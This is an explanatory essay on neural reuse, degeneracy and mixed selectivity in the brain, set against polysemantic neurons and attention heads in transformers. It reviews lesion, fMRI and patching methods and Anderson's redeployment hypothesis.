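# Neural reuse and degeneracy in brains as precedents for polysemantic components in neural networks

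## Regions, functions and components: the concepts needed

Neural reuse and degeneracy are two ways a brain can depart from a one-to-one match between parts and functions. Neural reuse is the use of one neural circuit for several cognitive purposes. Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. Both ideas belong to a two-century-old dispute over whether particular mental functions are located in particular parts of the brain.

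Researchers who study artificial neural networks have had a version of the same dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces some early work on networks to biology's neuron doctrine, which makes the single neuron the unit of structure and function in the nervous system. In that work, researchers examined artificial neurons one at a time and looked for the meaning of each. Many turned out to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features of the input.

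If brain regions do not have one function each, the parts of a trained network may not either. This matters in practice because anyone who corrects a network by changing one of its parts also changes whatever else that part does. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) ties the interpretability of an AI system to how far the system supports localization, the claim that a particular, identifiable part carries out a given function.

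### Two centuries of localization

In the early 1800s the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into separate organs for different mental faculties, and tried to infer their sizes from bumps on the skull. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) lists the number of faculties as 27, while Tizard's *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* lists it as 37. Gall's opponent Pierre Flourens cut away the hemispheres of pigeons layer by layer, found that sight and hearing disappeared together, and concluded in 1824 that the hemispheres work as a single organ. His surgery was crude, and Tizard is certain that it damaged more than the hemispheres. Opinion turned towards separate centres after 1861, when Paul Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe of a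 patient who had lost his speech and declared that area the centre for speech. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig produced different movements in dogs by passing a weak current through different points of the cortex. Physiologists spent the next thirty years drawing maps of the cortex, many of them wrong. David Ferrier, for example, placed the visual centre in the angular gyrus and assigned the occipital lobes, the part of the cortex that vision does depend on, to sensations from the internal organs. Tizard argues that these physiologists found centres partly because they had learned from the science of their day to expect elementary structures for elementary functions.

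Karl Lashley argued against localization in the 1920s. After removing cortex from various places in rats' brains, he concluded that the effect depended on how much was removed, not where; specialization seemed to him "less important than the mere mass of functional tissue". He used the term equipotentiality for the capacity of intact cortex to take over the functions of an injured part. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, report a later reanalysis of some of Lashley's data in which parietal damage harmed maze running regardless of its volume. From 1950 on, patients with very narrow deficits, such as the loss of face recognition, sustained support for localization, and brain imaging then made it the dominant view. Kanwisher (2016), in *Functional Specificity in the Human Brain*, a lecture by one of the leading localizers, contrasts the six labels on a surgeon's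 brain map of 1957 with the many specialized regions that imaging has added since 1990, most of which any competent laboratory can find again in a ten-minute scan. On the critics' side, Ozkirli and colleagues describe a replication attempt that reproduced almost none of several published links between brain structure and behaviour, and *The tip of the iceberg*, published in 2024, calls on human neuroscience to embrace anti-localizationism outright. The failed replications mostly concern differences between people, such as links between political orientation and the volume of a brain structure, so they do not count directly against Kanwisher's regions.

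### How neuroscientists assign a function to a brain part

The oldest method is to study damage. If an ability disappears after a lesion, the damaged area was presumably necessary for it. But natural lesions are usually large, and Ptak and colleagues note that even a small one can change activity far away. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that timing also matters, using the example of a song region in zebra finches. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution to singing.

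A single deficit may also arise simply because the lost task was the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which lesion A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while lesion B does the reverse. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery. But according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the classical view bases this inference on modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of largely independent subsystems, and that assumption is part of what the two camps dispute.

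Stimulation adds activity to a brain area, whereas a lesion removes it. Fritsch and Hitzig used both methods. They found that stimulating certain areas moved a limb, and that removing those areas interfered with voluntary movement. The main risk of stimulation is that the current spreads to other areas. Strong currents applied to the frontal lobes tended to excite the motor area as well, which helps to explain some of the inaccurate maps of the period. Today researchers can also stimulate the brain from outside the skull with magnetic pulses. Lesions and stimulation both show that a part makes a difference to behaviour, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. They distinguish this from causal role, the operation that the part performs, because disturbing any of several different operations could produce the same effect.

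Researchers can use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study uninjured brains. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow local neural activity after a delay. In the typical experiment that *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes, a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again, and the researchers compare the signal at each point during the task with the signal at rest. More careful designs instead subtract the signal recorded during a control task, such as looking at objects in a study of face perception. This method assumes that the remaining signal comes from the process that only the main task involves. The "function" assigned to a region therefore depends on the choice of control task, and a region equally active in both tasks does not appear on the map.

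The unit of the map is the voxel, a small block of tissue. Voxels in ordinary human fMRI measure 2 to 4 mm on each side, according to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, and cortical grey matter contains roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A voxel full of grey matter would then hold between 400,000 and 3.2 million neurons. The figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* imply about a third of that density. On either estimate, a voxel that responds to two tasks may contain neurons that serve both or a separate population for each, and its average signal does not distinguish between these possibilities.

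The signal is also indirect. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, reports strong blood-oxygen responses where neurons had stopped firing but were still receiving input. A region that appears active on a map may be exciting its neighbours, or inhibition within it may have risen.

Recording from single cells avoids the averaging. A microelectrode picks up the electrical spikes of a neuron next to its tip, and the experimenter varies the stimulus or the task to see what changes the neuron's firing rate. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to link neurons in the visual cortex to the orientation of lines. However, an electrode samples only a tiny fraction of the cells in a region. A recording, like a scan, also shows what information is present without showing that the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers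 could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. At each token's position it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. The vector is called the residual stream as it moves through the network.

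A layer usually has two stages. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second stage contains the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at one position and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result, the neuron's activation, multiplies a fixed output vector, which the layer adds back. Leaving out normalization and constant terms, one layer does this to the stream $x$ at one position:

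$$x' = x + \sum_h a_h, \qquad x'' = x' + \sum_i g_i(x')\,w_i$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $g_i(x')$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is that neuron's output vector. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can separate what each head or neuron contributed. A later component can build on an earlier contribution or cancel it.

A network's architecture specifies components such as neurons, heads and layers, but researchers have to find its features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", often as a direction $d$ in the space of activations. The product $x \cdot d$, where $x$ is the activation vector, then gives the strength of the feature, and $d$ need not line up with any single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic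 Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes a circuit that formed in an image-recognition network during training, without anyone designing it. In this circuit, neurons that detect simple edges feed neurons that detect lines, which feed neurons that detect curves.

Sharkey and colleagues judge that the components supplied by a network's architecture make poor units of explanation. Attention heads are polysemantic like neurons, some representations seem to span several layers, and a whole layer is too coarse a unit. One alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Hu and colleagues point out that the same activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way. Choosing how to divide a network into parts therefore means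 adopting a hypothesis, as it does for a brain.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation is the network counterpart of a lesion. The researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network performs. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. However, the component may never output zero in normal use, in which case part of the damage comes from giving later layers an input they do not normally receive. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output over many texts.

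Patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. A good model continues the sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" makes "Tom" the right continuation.

1. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and stores all its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on the altered sentence and records the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom".
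3. The researcher runs the altered sentence again, this time overwriting one head's output with the stored output from the original, and sees how far the difference moves back.

If the difference is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the altered one and 0 after the patch, patching the head has restored half of the gap. Patching in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the original, tests how much the normal behaviour depends on the head. The two directions can give different results. For example, when either of two heads can do a job alone, patching one into the altered run may restore much of the gap, while disturbing one in the original run does little harm.

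Ablation and patching share the problems of lesion studies. Later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, an effect called self-repair, and Hu and colleagues note that its size varies from input to input. Patching results can also change with how the researcher alters the input and which metric they use. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component has no part in a behaviour.

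### Four kinds of mapping

A structure–function mapping assigns functions to the parts of a system. It can take four forms, read here from parts to functions.

| Mapping | In a brain | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One region performs one function, and no other region performs it | One neuron responds to one feature, and no other neuron does |
| One-to-many | One region serves several tasks | One neuron responds to several unrelated features, or one head belongs to several circuits |
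| Many-to-one | Different regions can each perform the same function | Different heads can each produce the same effect |
| Many-to-many | Several regions each serve several tasks, and each task can draw on different regions | Several heads each belong to several circuits, and each circuit's job has more than one possible set of heads |

"Many-to-one" in the table means that each part can do the job alone, at least under some conditions. Several parts may also do a job jointly when none is enough alone, as when a pattern over many neurons represents an object. A brain scan can show several active regions in both cases, so the two look alike. Removing one part at a time can tell them apart, unless compensation hides the damage.

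The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe decomposition and localization as paired research strategies, in which investigators break a system's behaviour into simpler operations and then assign each operation to a part. The strategies are fallible, and they work only where interactions within subsystems matter more than interactions between them. But investigators can learn from a failed assignment how to divide the behaviour differently.

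On this account, localization is compatible with shared parts. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, states that a region need not be exclusive to one function, because various processes can use the same subtask. A region can then map one-to-many onto tasks but one-to-one onto the operation it contributes to all of them. Much of the disagreement between localizers and their critics depends on whether a writer uses "function" to mean the task or the operation.

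Daniel Weiskopf, another philosopher, does think that localization requires a one-to-one mapping. According to *Integrative Modeling and the Role of Neural Constraints*, a 2017 commentary, he argues that where the regions for two functions overlap, we cannot always modify one function without the other, which casts doubt on there being two mechanisms. He also argues that an observer should be able to infer the mental process from the active region. The commentary replies that Weiskopf has anatomical regions in mind and would need to show that whole networks overlap. It adds that better imaging may yet support the inference from activity to process, but this reply relies on future results.

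Saha and colleagues have evidence that bears on Weiskopf's first reason, though it comes from artificial networks. They studied small recurrent networks, which process a task step by step in time, trained on eleven cognitive tasks. Two of these tasks have no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both tasks, and ablating sets of neurons produced no double dissociation, scoring 0.00 on an index that accounts for both selective and collateral damage. The researchers then looked for a rotation of the activation space that would give each task its own subspace, a group of directions running across many neurons. Ablating these subspaces raised the index to 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation instead of a rotation raised it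 to 0.47. The tasks could therefore be disrupted separately even though they shared neurons. This was a favourable case, because the search used the correct outputs of both tasks, and two tasks that do have a computation in common may be harder to disrupt separately.

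## Evidence that cortical regions serve many kinds of task

Broca's area, the supposed centre for speech, also becomes active when people prepare a movement, imitate an action, imagine a body in motion or listen to music. In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson collected many such cases. To explain them, he argued that evolution and learning commonly put existing circuits to new purposes, often while keeping the old ones. A typical region would then serve several kinds of task.

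### The massive redeployment hypothesis

Anderson's theory of neural reuse, the massive redeployment hypothesis, starts from the idea that evolution will often favour adapting an existing circuit over building a new one. Anderson (2007), in *Massive redeployment, exaptation, and the functional integration of cognitive operations*, compares this to software engineering, where a programmer can call an existing component from a new program without disturbing the older programs that use it. Anderson uses "massive" to claim that such reuse is the norm and that it crosses the boundaries between domains such as language, perception and motor control.

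Anderson's hypothesis falls between localization and holism. A strict localizer holds that a region serves only one cognitive function and does the same thing each time it is active, while a holist denies both claims. Anderson thinks that regions serve more than one function but do the same thing each time. In the 2010 article's terms, a circuit has one "working" (the low-level operation it performs) and many "uses" (the tasks it serves). One of Anderson's examples is a circuit in the left angular gyrus that seems to support both awareness of one's fingers and arithmetic. The circuit might work something like a storage array, which can hold information about fingers or numbers.

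The evidence that a circuit does the same thing in every task is indirect. In 2007 Anderson conceded that there was no direct evidence, but argued that what a circuit does depends on its connections, so it should do the same thing as long as those stay the same. The 2010 article adds an argument about wiring. Long connections use more energy, and if any small patch of cortex could do any job, the brain could keep the circuits for each function close together. They are scattered, which suggests that each circuit suits only some jobs.

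Three predictions follow from the hypothesis. A typical region should be active in many kinds of task. Older regions should serve more tasks than newer ones, because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved functions should use more regions, spread more widely across the brain, because more circuits already existed when these functions appeared and the useful ones were not necessarily close together. If the brain had evolved by adding a dedicated circuit for each new ability, most regions would have few uses, and the regions serving each function would be close together.

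### Counting the domains that activate each region

Anderson used a database of 2,603 fMRI studies to test whether typical brain regions serve many kinds of task. The researchers in each study scanned the whole brains of healthy adults and subtracted the activity measured during a control task.

1. Anderson sorted the studies into eleven domains: performing, inhibiting and observing actions; vision and hearing; and attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. He left out any study that belonged to more than one domain.
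2. He divided the cortex into 998 small regions and assigned each reported activation to the region with the nearest centre, discarding activations more than 13 mm from any centre. This left 1,469 experiments with 10,701 activations.
3. He counted, for each region, the domains that had produced at least one activation there.

He then repeated the count with 66 large regions.

| | Small regions | Large regions |
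|---|---|---|
| Regions in the division | 998 | 66 |
| Active in at least one domain | 968 | 66 |
| Active in two or more domains | 889 (91.8% of those active) | 65 (98.5%) |
| Mean number of domains per active region | 4.32 | 9.09 |

The overlap extended beyond perception and action. Of the 196 small regions that no perception or action task had activated, 143 were active in two or more of the other six domains.

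These averages depend heavily on how finely one divides the cortex. Large regions received about 162 activations on average and small ones about 11. A single activation was enough to credit a region with a domain, so one misplaced coordinate or badly chosen control task could add a domain to the count. Sparse data can also lower the count by hiding some of a small region's uses. The count ignores proportions, so a region with ten language activations and one memory activation scores two, the same as a region with equal numbers of each.

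### Evolutionary age, scatter and co-activation

The evidence that older regions serve more tasks is weaker. Neuroscientists do not agree on which parts of the cortex are older, so Anderson assumed that areas at the back of the brain are older than areas at the front. In the 2007 data, which covered 135 imaging tasks, areas further forward were active in fewer tasks (r = −0.412). In the larger database, regions further forward were active in fewer domains (r = −0.312). Position accounts for about 17% of the variation in the 2007 data and 10% in the larger database.

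Anderson called the assumption about age crude but still found the result striking, because on the traditional view the visual areas at the back of the brain are the most specialized, and the correlation should be the opposite. But visual areas might also score highly because so many experiments present their material on a screen. If the control task is visually simpler than the main task, some visual activity remains after the subtraction.

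To measure how widely functions are scattered across the cortex, Anderson drew a graph of the Brodmann areas, which are numbered regions defined by cell structure, and linked areas that share a border. A task's scatter is the average number of steps between the areas it activates. Language tasks averaged 4.82 steps, perception tasks 3.71 and attention tasks 3.13. Anderson's larger 2008 study of eight domains again found language the most scattered and attention the least, but only seven of the 28 differences between pairs of domains were significant. The result fits the hypothesis if language is the newest of these functions. But language tasks may be more scattered simply because they involve more operations than attention tasks do.

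Although the domains share many regions, Anderson found that each has its own pattern of co-activation, the tendency of regions to be active in the same experiments. In a hypothetical example, language and memory might both use regions A, B, C and D, with A and B active together in language tasks and A and C active together in memory tasks. We would expect this if the brain combined the same parts in different arrangements. But co-activation is a statistical pattern across experiments, and two regions can be active together without exchanging information.

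### Functional fingerprints

In the book *After Phrenology* (2014), Anderson replaces the simple count of domains with a functional fingerprint, a profile of how a region's activations divide among the domains. If $p_k$ is the share of activations that come from domain $k$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

measures how diverse the fingerprint is. It is zero when all the activations come from one domain and highest when they divide equally. Three areas from Anderson's 2007 data illustrate the range. With four domains, the highest possible value of $H$ is 2.

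| Brodmann area | Attention | Imagery | Language | Perception | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, left (visual cortex) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.99 |
| 46, right (frontal lobe) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.44 |
| 38, left (tip of the temporal lobe) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Area 18 is part of visual cortex, yet its fingerprint is almost perfectly even across the four kinds of task. The language tasks in these data included reading and telling words from non-words, so the fingerprint may reflect little more than people looking at something in all four kinds of task. A defender of localization would call this a failure of the control tasks. Anderson could call it one working with four uses, and the fingerprint alone does not show which description is better.

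Fingerprints let Anderson describe a region as diverse without implying that it is interchangeable with its neighbours, because two regions can serve the same eight domains in very different proportions. The book also relaxes the idea that each region has a fixed working. It describes a region as having a set of dispositions that make it more useful in some coalitions of regions than in others.

### The case for whole-brain activity

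Some critics of localization, including the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, go further than Anderson, who still assigns something definite to each region. *Predictive brains* draws on Pessoa's work on emotion and cognition to describe a brain in which each region takes part in many functions and many regions carry out each function. Pessoa also co-wrote *The tip of the iceberg*, whose title compares the activations on a typical brain map to the visible part of something much larger.

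In *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that a dedicated group of neurons produces each category of mental event, such as fear. They also doubt that any such match would hold across people and contexts, and that researchers can study a group of neurons apart from the rest of the brain, the body and the surroundings. In their view, a mental event arises from activity across the whole brain.

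Part of the evidence comes from scanning the same people for much longer than usual. In one study, participants distinguished letters from numbers. After 25 trials, the signal had risen significantly in about 20% of brain voxels, mostly in primary visual cortex. After 500 trials, it had risen in about 72%. When the researchers also stopped assuming that the blood response has the same shape everywhere, they found responses in an average of 96% of voxels. The isolated spots on ordinary brain maps therefore result partly from short scans and strict statistical thresholds.

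With enough trials, a statistical test can detect very small changes, including any caused by alertness or breathing, so the result does not show that 96% of the brain helps to tell letters from numbers. Proponents of localization claim that a region responds much more strongly to one kind of material than to others, which is compatible with a faint response everywhere else.

Westlin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that widespread signals may be by-products. They reply that lesion studies cannot settle the matter, because a lesion may cut fibres that only pass through the area, and because it shows what the remaining brain can do rather than what the area did. Yet some of their best evidence that an unexpected signal contributes to a task also comes from an intervention. After prolonged blindfolding, people's visual cortex responded more strongly to touch, and disrupting it with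 magnetic pulses made them worse at distinguishing Braille characters. The pulses did not have this effect on people who had not worn blindfolds. Visual cortex can evidently serve touch after a period without sight, but the experiment gives no indication that it did so before.

The same doubt applies to Anderson's counts, because they record only activity. He has better evidence for a few cases. Stimulating a site in the left angular gyrus during surgery disrupted both calculation and finger awareness, and magnetic pulses over the same area disrupted both finger awareness and number comparison. Stimulation spreads, however, so the two abilities might still depend on separate tissue a few millimetres apart.

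Lesions also provide an argument against reuse. If regions serve many tasks, damage should rarely cause the very narrow deficits that some patients have. Anderson replies that these patients are exceptions, that even some of the most famous had several deficits, and that local damage can cause a specific deficit even in a system without modules.

### How pooling brains creates false overlap

A more damaging objection to the 2010 figures is that they combine data from different people, whose functional areas sit in slightly different places. Suppose everyone has a language area directly behind a memory area, with no overlap. If the border lies 5 mm further forward in one person than in another, the strip between the two borders handles language in the first brain and memory in the second. Averaging the two brains makes that strip look like a region with both functions.

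EvLab, Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns of exactly this result in *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?*, and refers readers to a fuller treatment that Fedorenko wrote with Alfonso Nieto-Castañón in 2012. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, extend the criticism to meta-analyses that pool activation peaks across studies, as Anderson's count does. Researchers can object to averaging across brains without believing that functions are localized. Nieto-Castañón also co-wrote the paper by Westlin and colleagues, which criticizes averaging for treating people as interchangeable.

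Researchers can use a functional localizer, a short scan that finds a region in each person by its response, and then measure how that region responds to other tasks. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) used this method on Broca's area. Forty people read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. Voxels that responded more to sentences were candidates for a language region, while those that responded more to the non-words, which were harder to remember, were candidates for a region sensitive to mental effort in general. Subsets of the forty then did easy and hard versions of six other tasks, which involved arithmetic, short-term memory or suppressing a habitual response.

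The researchers found language voxels and general voxels side by side in at least 90% of participants. In the front part of Broca's area, Brodmann area 45, the language voxels did not respond more to the hard version of any of the six tasks. In the rear part, area 44, the general voxels responded more to the hard version of all six. Much of the apparent versatility of Broca's area could therefore come from treating two neighbouring regions as one.

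The separation is less clear in the language voxels of area 44. They responded more when people had to remember more digits and during the harder version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Each effect was a signal change of 0.28%, not far below the 0.32% difference between sentences and non-words. *Domain-general and domain-specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, a 2023 meta-analysis, also found that language and non-language networks overlapped towards the upper rear of this part of the frontal lobe, although pooling results from different studies could have produced that overlap.

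None of the six tasks asked participants to imitate an action, imagine a movement or listen to music, the activities that made Broca's area a leading example of reuse. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether imitation, for instance, engages the language voxels or their neighbours.

Later work has found similar borders elsewhere. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* compared neighbouring frontal regions in nine people. One region responded to a heavier memory load whether people were remembering letters, faces, scenes or words, while the language region responded to none of these increases. *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, explains why language regions look less selective when researchers place them at fixed coordinates. In any one person, the fixed location misses some language voxels and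 includes some from the neighbouring general system. The study also identified 17 language-responsive areas outside the core network and its right-hemisphere counterpart, so careful localization can reveal additional areas involved in a function as well as separate areas with different functions.

Task labels can create false overlap even within one brain. A database lists an experiment under "language" because the experimenter meant to study language, but the participants may also have had to compare items, make a decision and press a button. Campbell and Tyler (2018), in *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain*, argue that general regions appear in language studies because of such demands. When their laboratory measured how people process grammar without giving them a task, only a left frontal and temporal system and the auditory network became active.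 Adding a task also activated several general networks. Such demands probably explain some of the overlap between language, memory and reasoning in Anderson's database, since subtracting the activity measured during a control task removes their effect only when the control task is equally demanding.

### General and specialized regions in individual brains

The 2013 study by Fedorenko and colleagues found that some regions respond to many kinds of task even when each brain is measured separately, a method that might have split every multi-purpose region into specialized neighbours. The study used the same seven tasks, including the reading task. In each person, the researchers searched 18 anatomical areas across the frontal and parietal lobes for voxels that responded more to non-words than to sentences, then measured those voxels during the other tasks. Most of the resulting regions responded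 more to the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. On average, at least half of their voxels showed significant effects individually. Regions in the temporal poles, tested in the same way, did not show this pattern.

These general regions make up the multiple-demand system, a name John Duncan introduced. Each region serves many tasks, but the study looked for voxels that respond to difficulty, which all seven tasks have in common. The regions could therefore be performing one operation, such as directing attention or keeping a goal in mind, whenever a task is hard. *Fusion and Fission of Cognitive Functions in the Human Parietal Cortex* gives a similar explanation for the upper parietal cortex, where attention, calculation, decisions about tool use and some language tasks overlap. This fits Anderson's idea of one working with many uses. However, a system for general control may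 have been general from the start, so the evidence does not show that a circuit with an earlier, specialized purpose acquired a new one, as in the example of fingers and numbers.

The same method also keeps finding specialized regions. In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) had 20 people watch clips of faces, scenes, bodies, objects or words while doing unrelated tasks with spoken stories, arithmetic, nonsense speech or scrambled sound. Fourteen minutes of scanning was enough to find most of 14 well-known regions and systems, including face areas and the multiple-demand system, in most participants. For each region, the researchers selected the most responsive 10% of voxels within a larger search area and measured their responses in separate data. Most of these regions responded about twice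 as strongly to their preferred material as to anything else.

When Marvi and colleagues averaged the whole search area instead, selectivity was weak in every case. A search area has to be large enough to contain the region in anyone's brain, so in any one brain most of it is other tissue. Anderson's and Kanwisher's results therefore differ partly because their methods measure pieces of cortex of different sizes. Critics of localization can fairly answer that measuring the most selective tenth of an area reveals little about the rest, and that ten conditions sample only a small part of what people do. The practical reason for pooling data across brains is also getting weaker, because the language regions can now be found with a 3.5-minute scan (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*).

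### Separate populations inside general regions

A voxel that responds to seven tasks may still contain different neurons for each task. Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024) looked for signs of this with three pairs of tasks in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*. In one pair, people saw the same coloured disks and either chose among six buttons or withheld a response. In another, they memorized the locations or shapes of objects. In the third, they pressed a button in response to a face or spoke in response to a sound.

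For each region, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two tasks in a pair by the pattern of activity across voxels, and tested it on a scan not used in training. They first subtracted the region's average activity, so a stronger overall response to one task could not help the classifier. If the same neurons had handled both tasks in the same way, the classifier should have performed at chance. In every multiple-demand region, it could distinguish at least one pair. The researchers also searched the rest of the cortex for areas where it could distinguish all three pairs, and 55.2% of the surface of those areas lay within the multiple-demand system.

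Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues conclude that general regions are mosaics of specialized populations, but their data are only evidence against a uniform population that treats all tasks alike. A classifier can succeed when some voxels respond only slightly more to one task, and accuracy in studies of these regions is generally below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A region in which the classifier distinguishes one pair of tasks may still use the same neurons for the other two pairs. The researchers also say that they cannot exclude mixed selectivity, in which single neurons respond to combinations of task variables, or neurons that serve every task, although they think the latter are rare. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, Jackson, Rich, Duncan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that general regions code a rule differently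 depending on whether people see or hear the stimulus.

Reuse at the level of regions survives these tests, but it is probably less common than the 91.8% figure suggests, because pooled coordinates and shared task demands both inflate it. The multiple-demand system is the best-supported case. The language regions are mostly a counterexample on the tasks tried so far, though area 44 may be an exception. Anderson's further claim, that a circuit performs the same working in each of its uses, is still open because none of these scans identifies the operation that a region performs. A difference in voxel patterns could come from separate populations of neurons or from one population that responds differently to each task. Telling these apart requires recordings from individual neurons.

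## How one population of neurons serves several tasks

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, have mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a combination of variables, such as what an animal has just seen and what it has to do next. This is the closest biological parallel to polysemanticity, but the variables that a prefrontal neuron combines in an experiment usually belong to the same task, whereas the features of a polysemantic component are unrelated.

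### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which analysed the activity of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember both, in order. In some blocks of trials, they then saw a second sequence and judged whether it matched the first. In other blocks, they saw three objects together and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. Four possible objects gave 12 ordered pairs, so the two tasks made 24 conditions.

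Some neurons had a simple preference, such as firing more in the recall task. To test how much the population depended on such preferences, the researchers added noise to each neuron's responses until its average activity was the same in both tasks. A decoder could still identify the task from the pattern of activity across neurons, and it became more accurate as it used more of them. This worked because a neuron with equal averages may still respond more to one pair of objects during recall and to another pair during recognition. The pattern across many such neurons therefore differs between combinations of objects and task, which lets the decoder identify the task.

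### Why a nonlinear mixture is useful

Suppose an animal has to press a lever for a high tone in one task and for a low tone in another. Let $a$ be the task (0 for the first, 1 for the second) and $b$ the tone (0 for low, 1 for high). The animal should press when exactly one of them is 1, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule.

A downstream neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold $\theta$ is a linear readout. If its inputs have pure selectivity, one for $a$ and one for $b$, it presses when $w_1a + w_2b > \theta$. The four conditions then require

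$$0 \le \theta,\qquad w_1 > \theta,\qquad w_2 > \theta,\qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

The two middle conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, which contradicts the last, so no choice of weights works. Neurons that mix the variables linearly, with responses such as $2a + 3b$, do not help, because any weighted sum of their responses is still a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

Adding one neuron that fires only when both variables are 1 solves the problem.

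| Task $a$ | Tone $b$ | Mixed neuron $ab$ | Readout $a + b - 2ab$ | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The mixed neuron's response to a combination of features is not the sum of its responses to the separate features. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* calls this kind of response nonlinear. An ordinary neuron with a firing threshold can behave this way. A linear readout can implement 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for the four conditions with pure selectivity, and all 16 with the mixed neuron, because the four activity patterns no longer lie in one plane.

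Rigotti and colleagues found that the monkeys' recorded activity also spread over many dimensions, and that the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. A decoder could identify the remembered objects about as well on those trials as on correct ones. The mistakes were therefore correlated more with a loss of nonlinear mixing than with a loss of the memory itself, but this doesn't show that the loss of mixing caused them.

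Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixing may also protect information from noise. Suppose one set of neurons codes an object's colour and another codes its shape, with one neuron for each value. Each object activates two neurons, and a change of colour replaces one of them. If each combination of colour and shape has its own neuron instead, each object activates one neuron and any change replaces it. For the same total of squared firing rates, the squared distance between the patterns for a red square and a green square is twice as large in the second code, so noise is less likely to confuse them. However, the second code needs 100 neurons to represent ten colours and ten shapes, while the first needs only 20.

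Researchers disagree about how much nonlinear mixing there is. Johnston and colleagues describe it as present to some degree almost everywhere that features are represented together, from sensory to motor areas. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only a limited amount in two areas where the theory would predict plenty, with more in the prefrontal area. Both could be right if most neurons mix weakly, but a readout would then have less nonlinear signal to use than the XOR example suggests.

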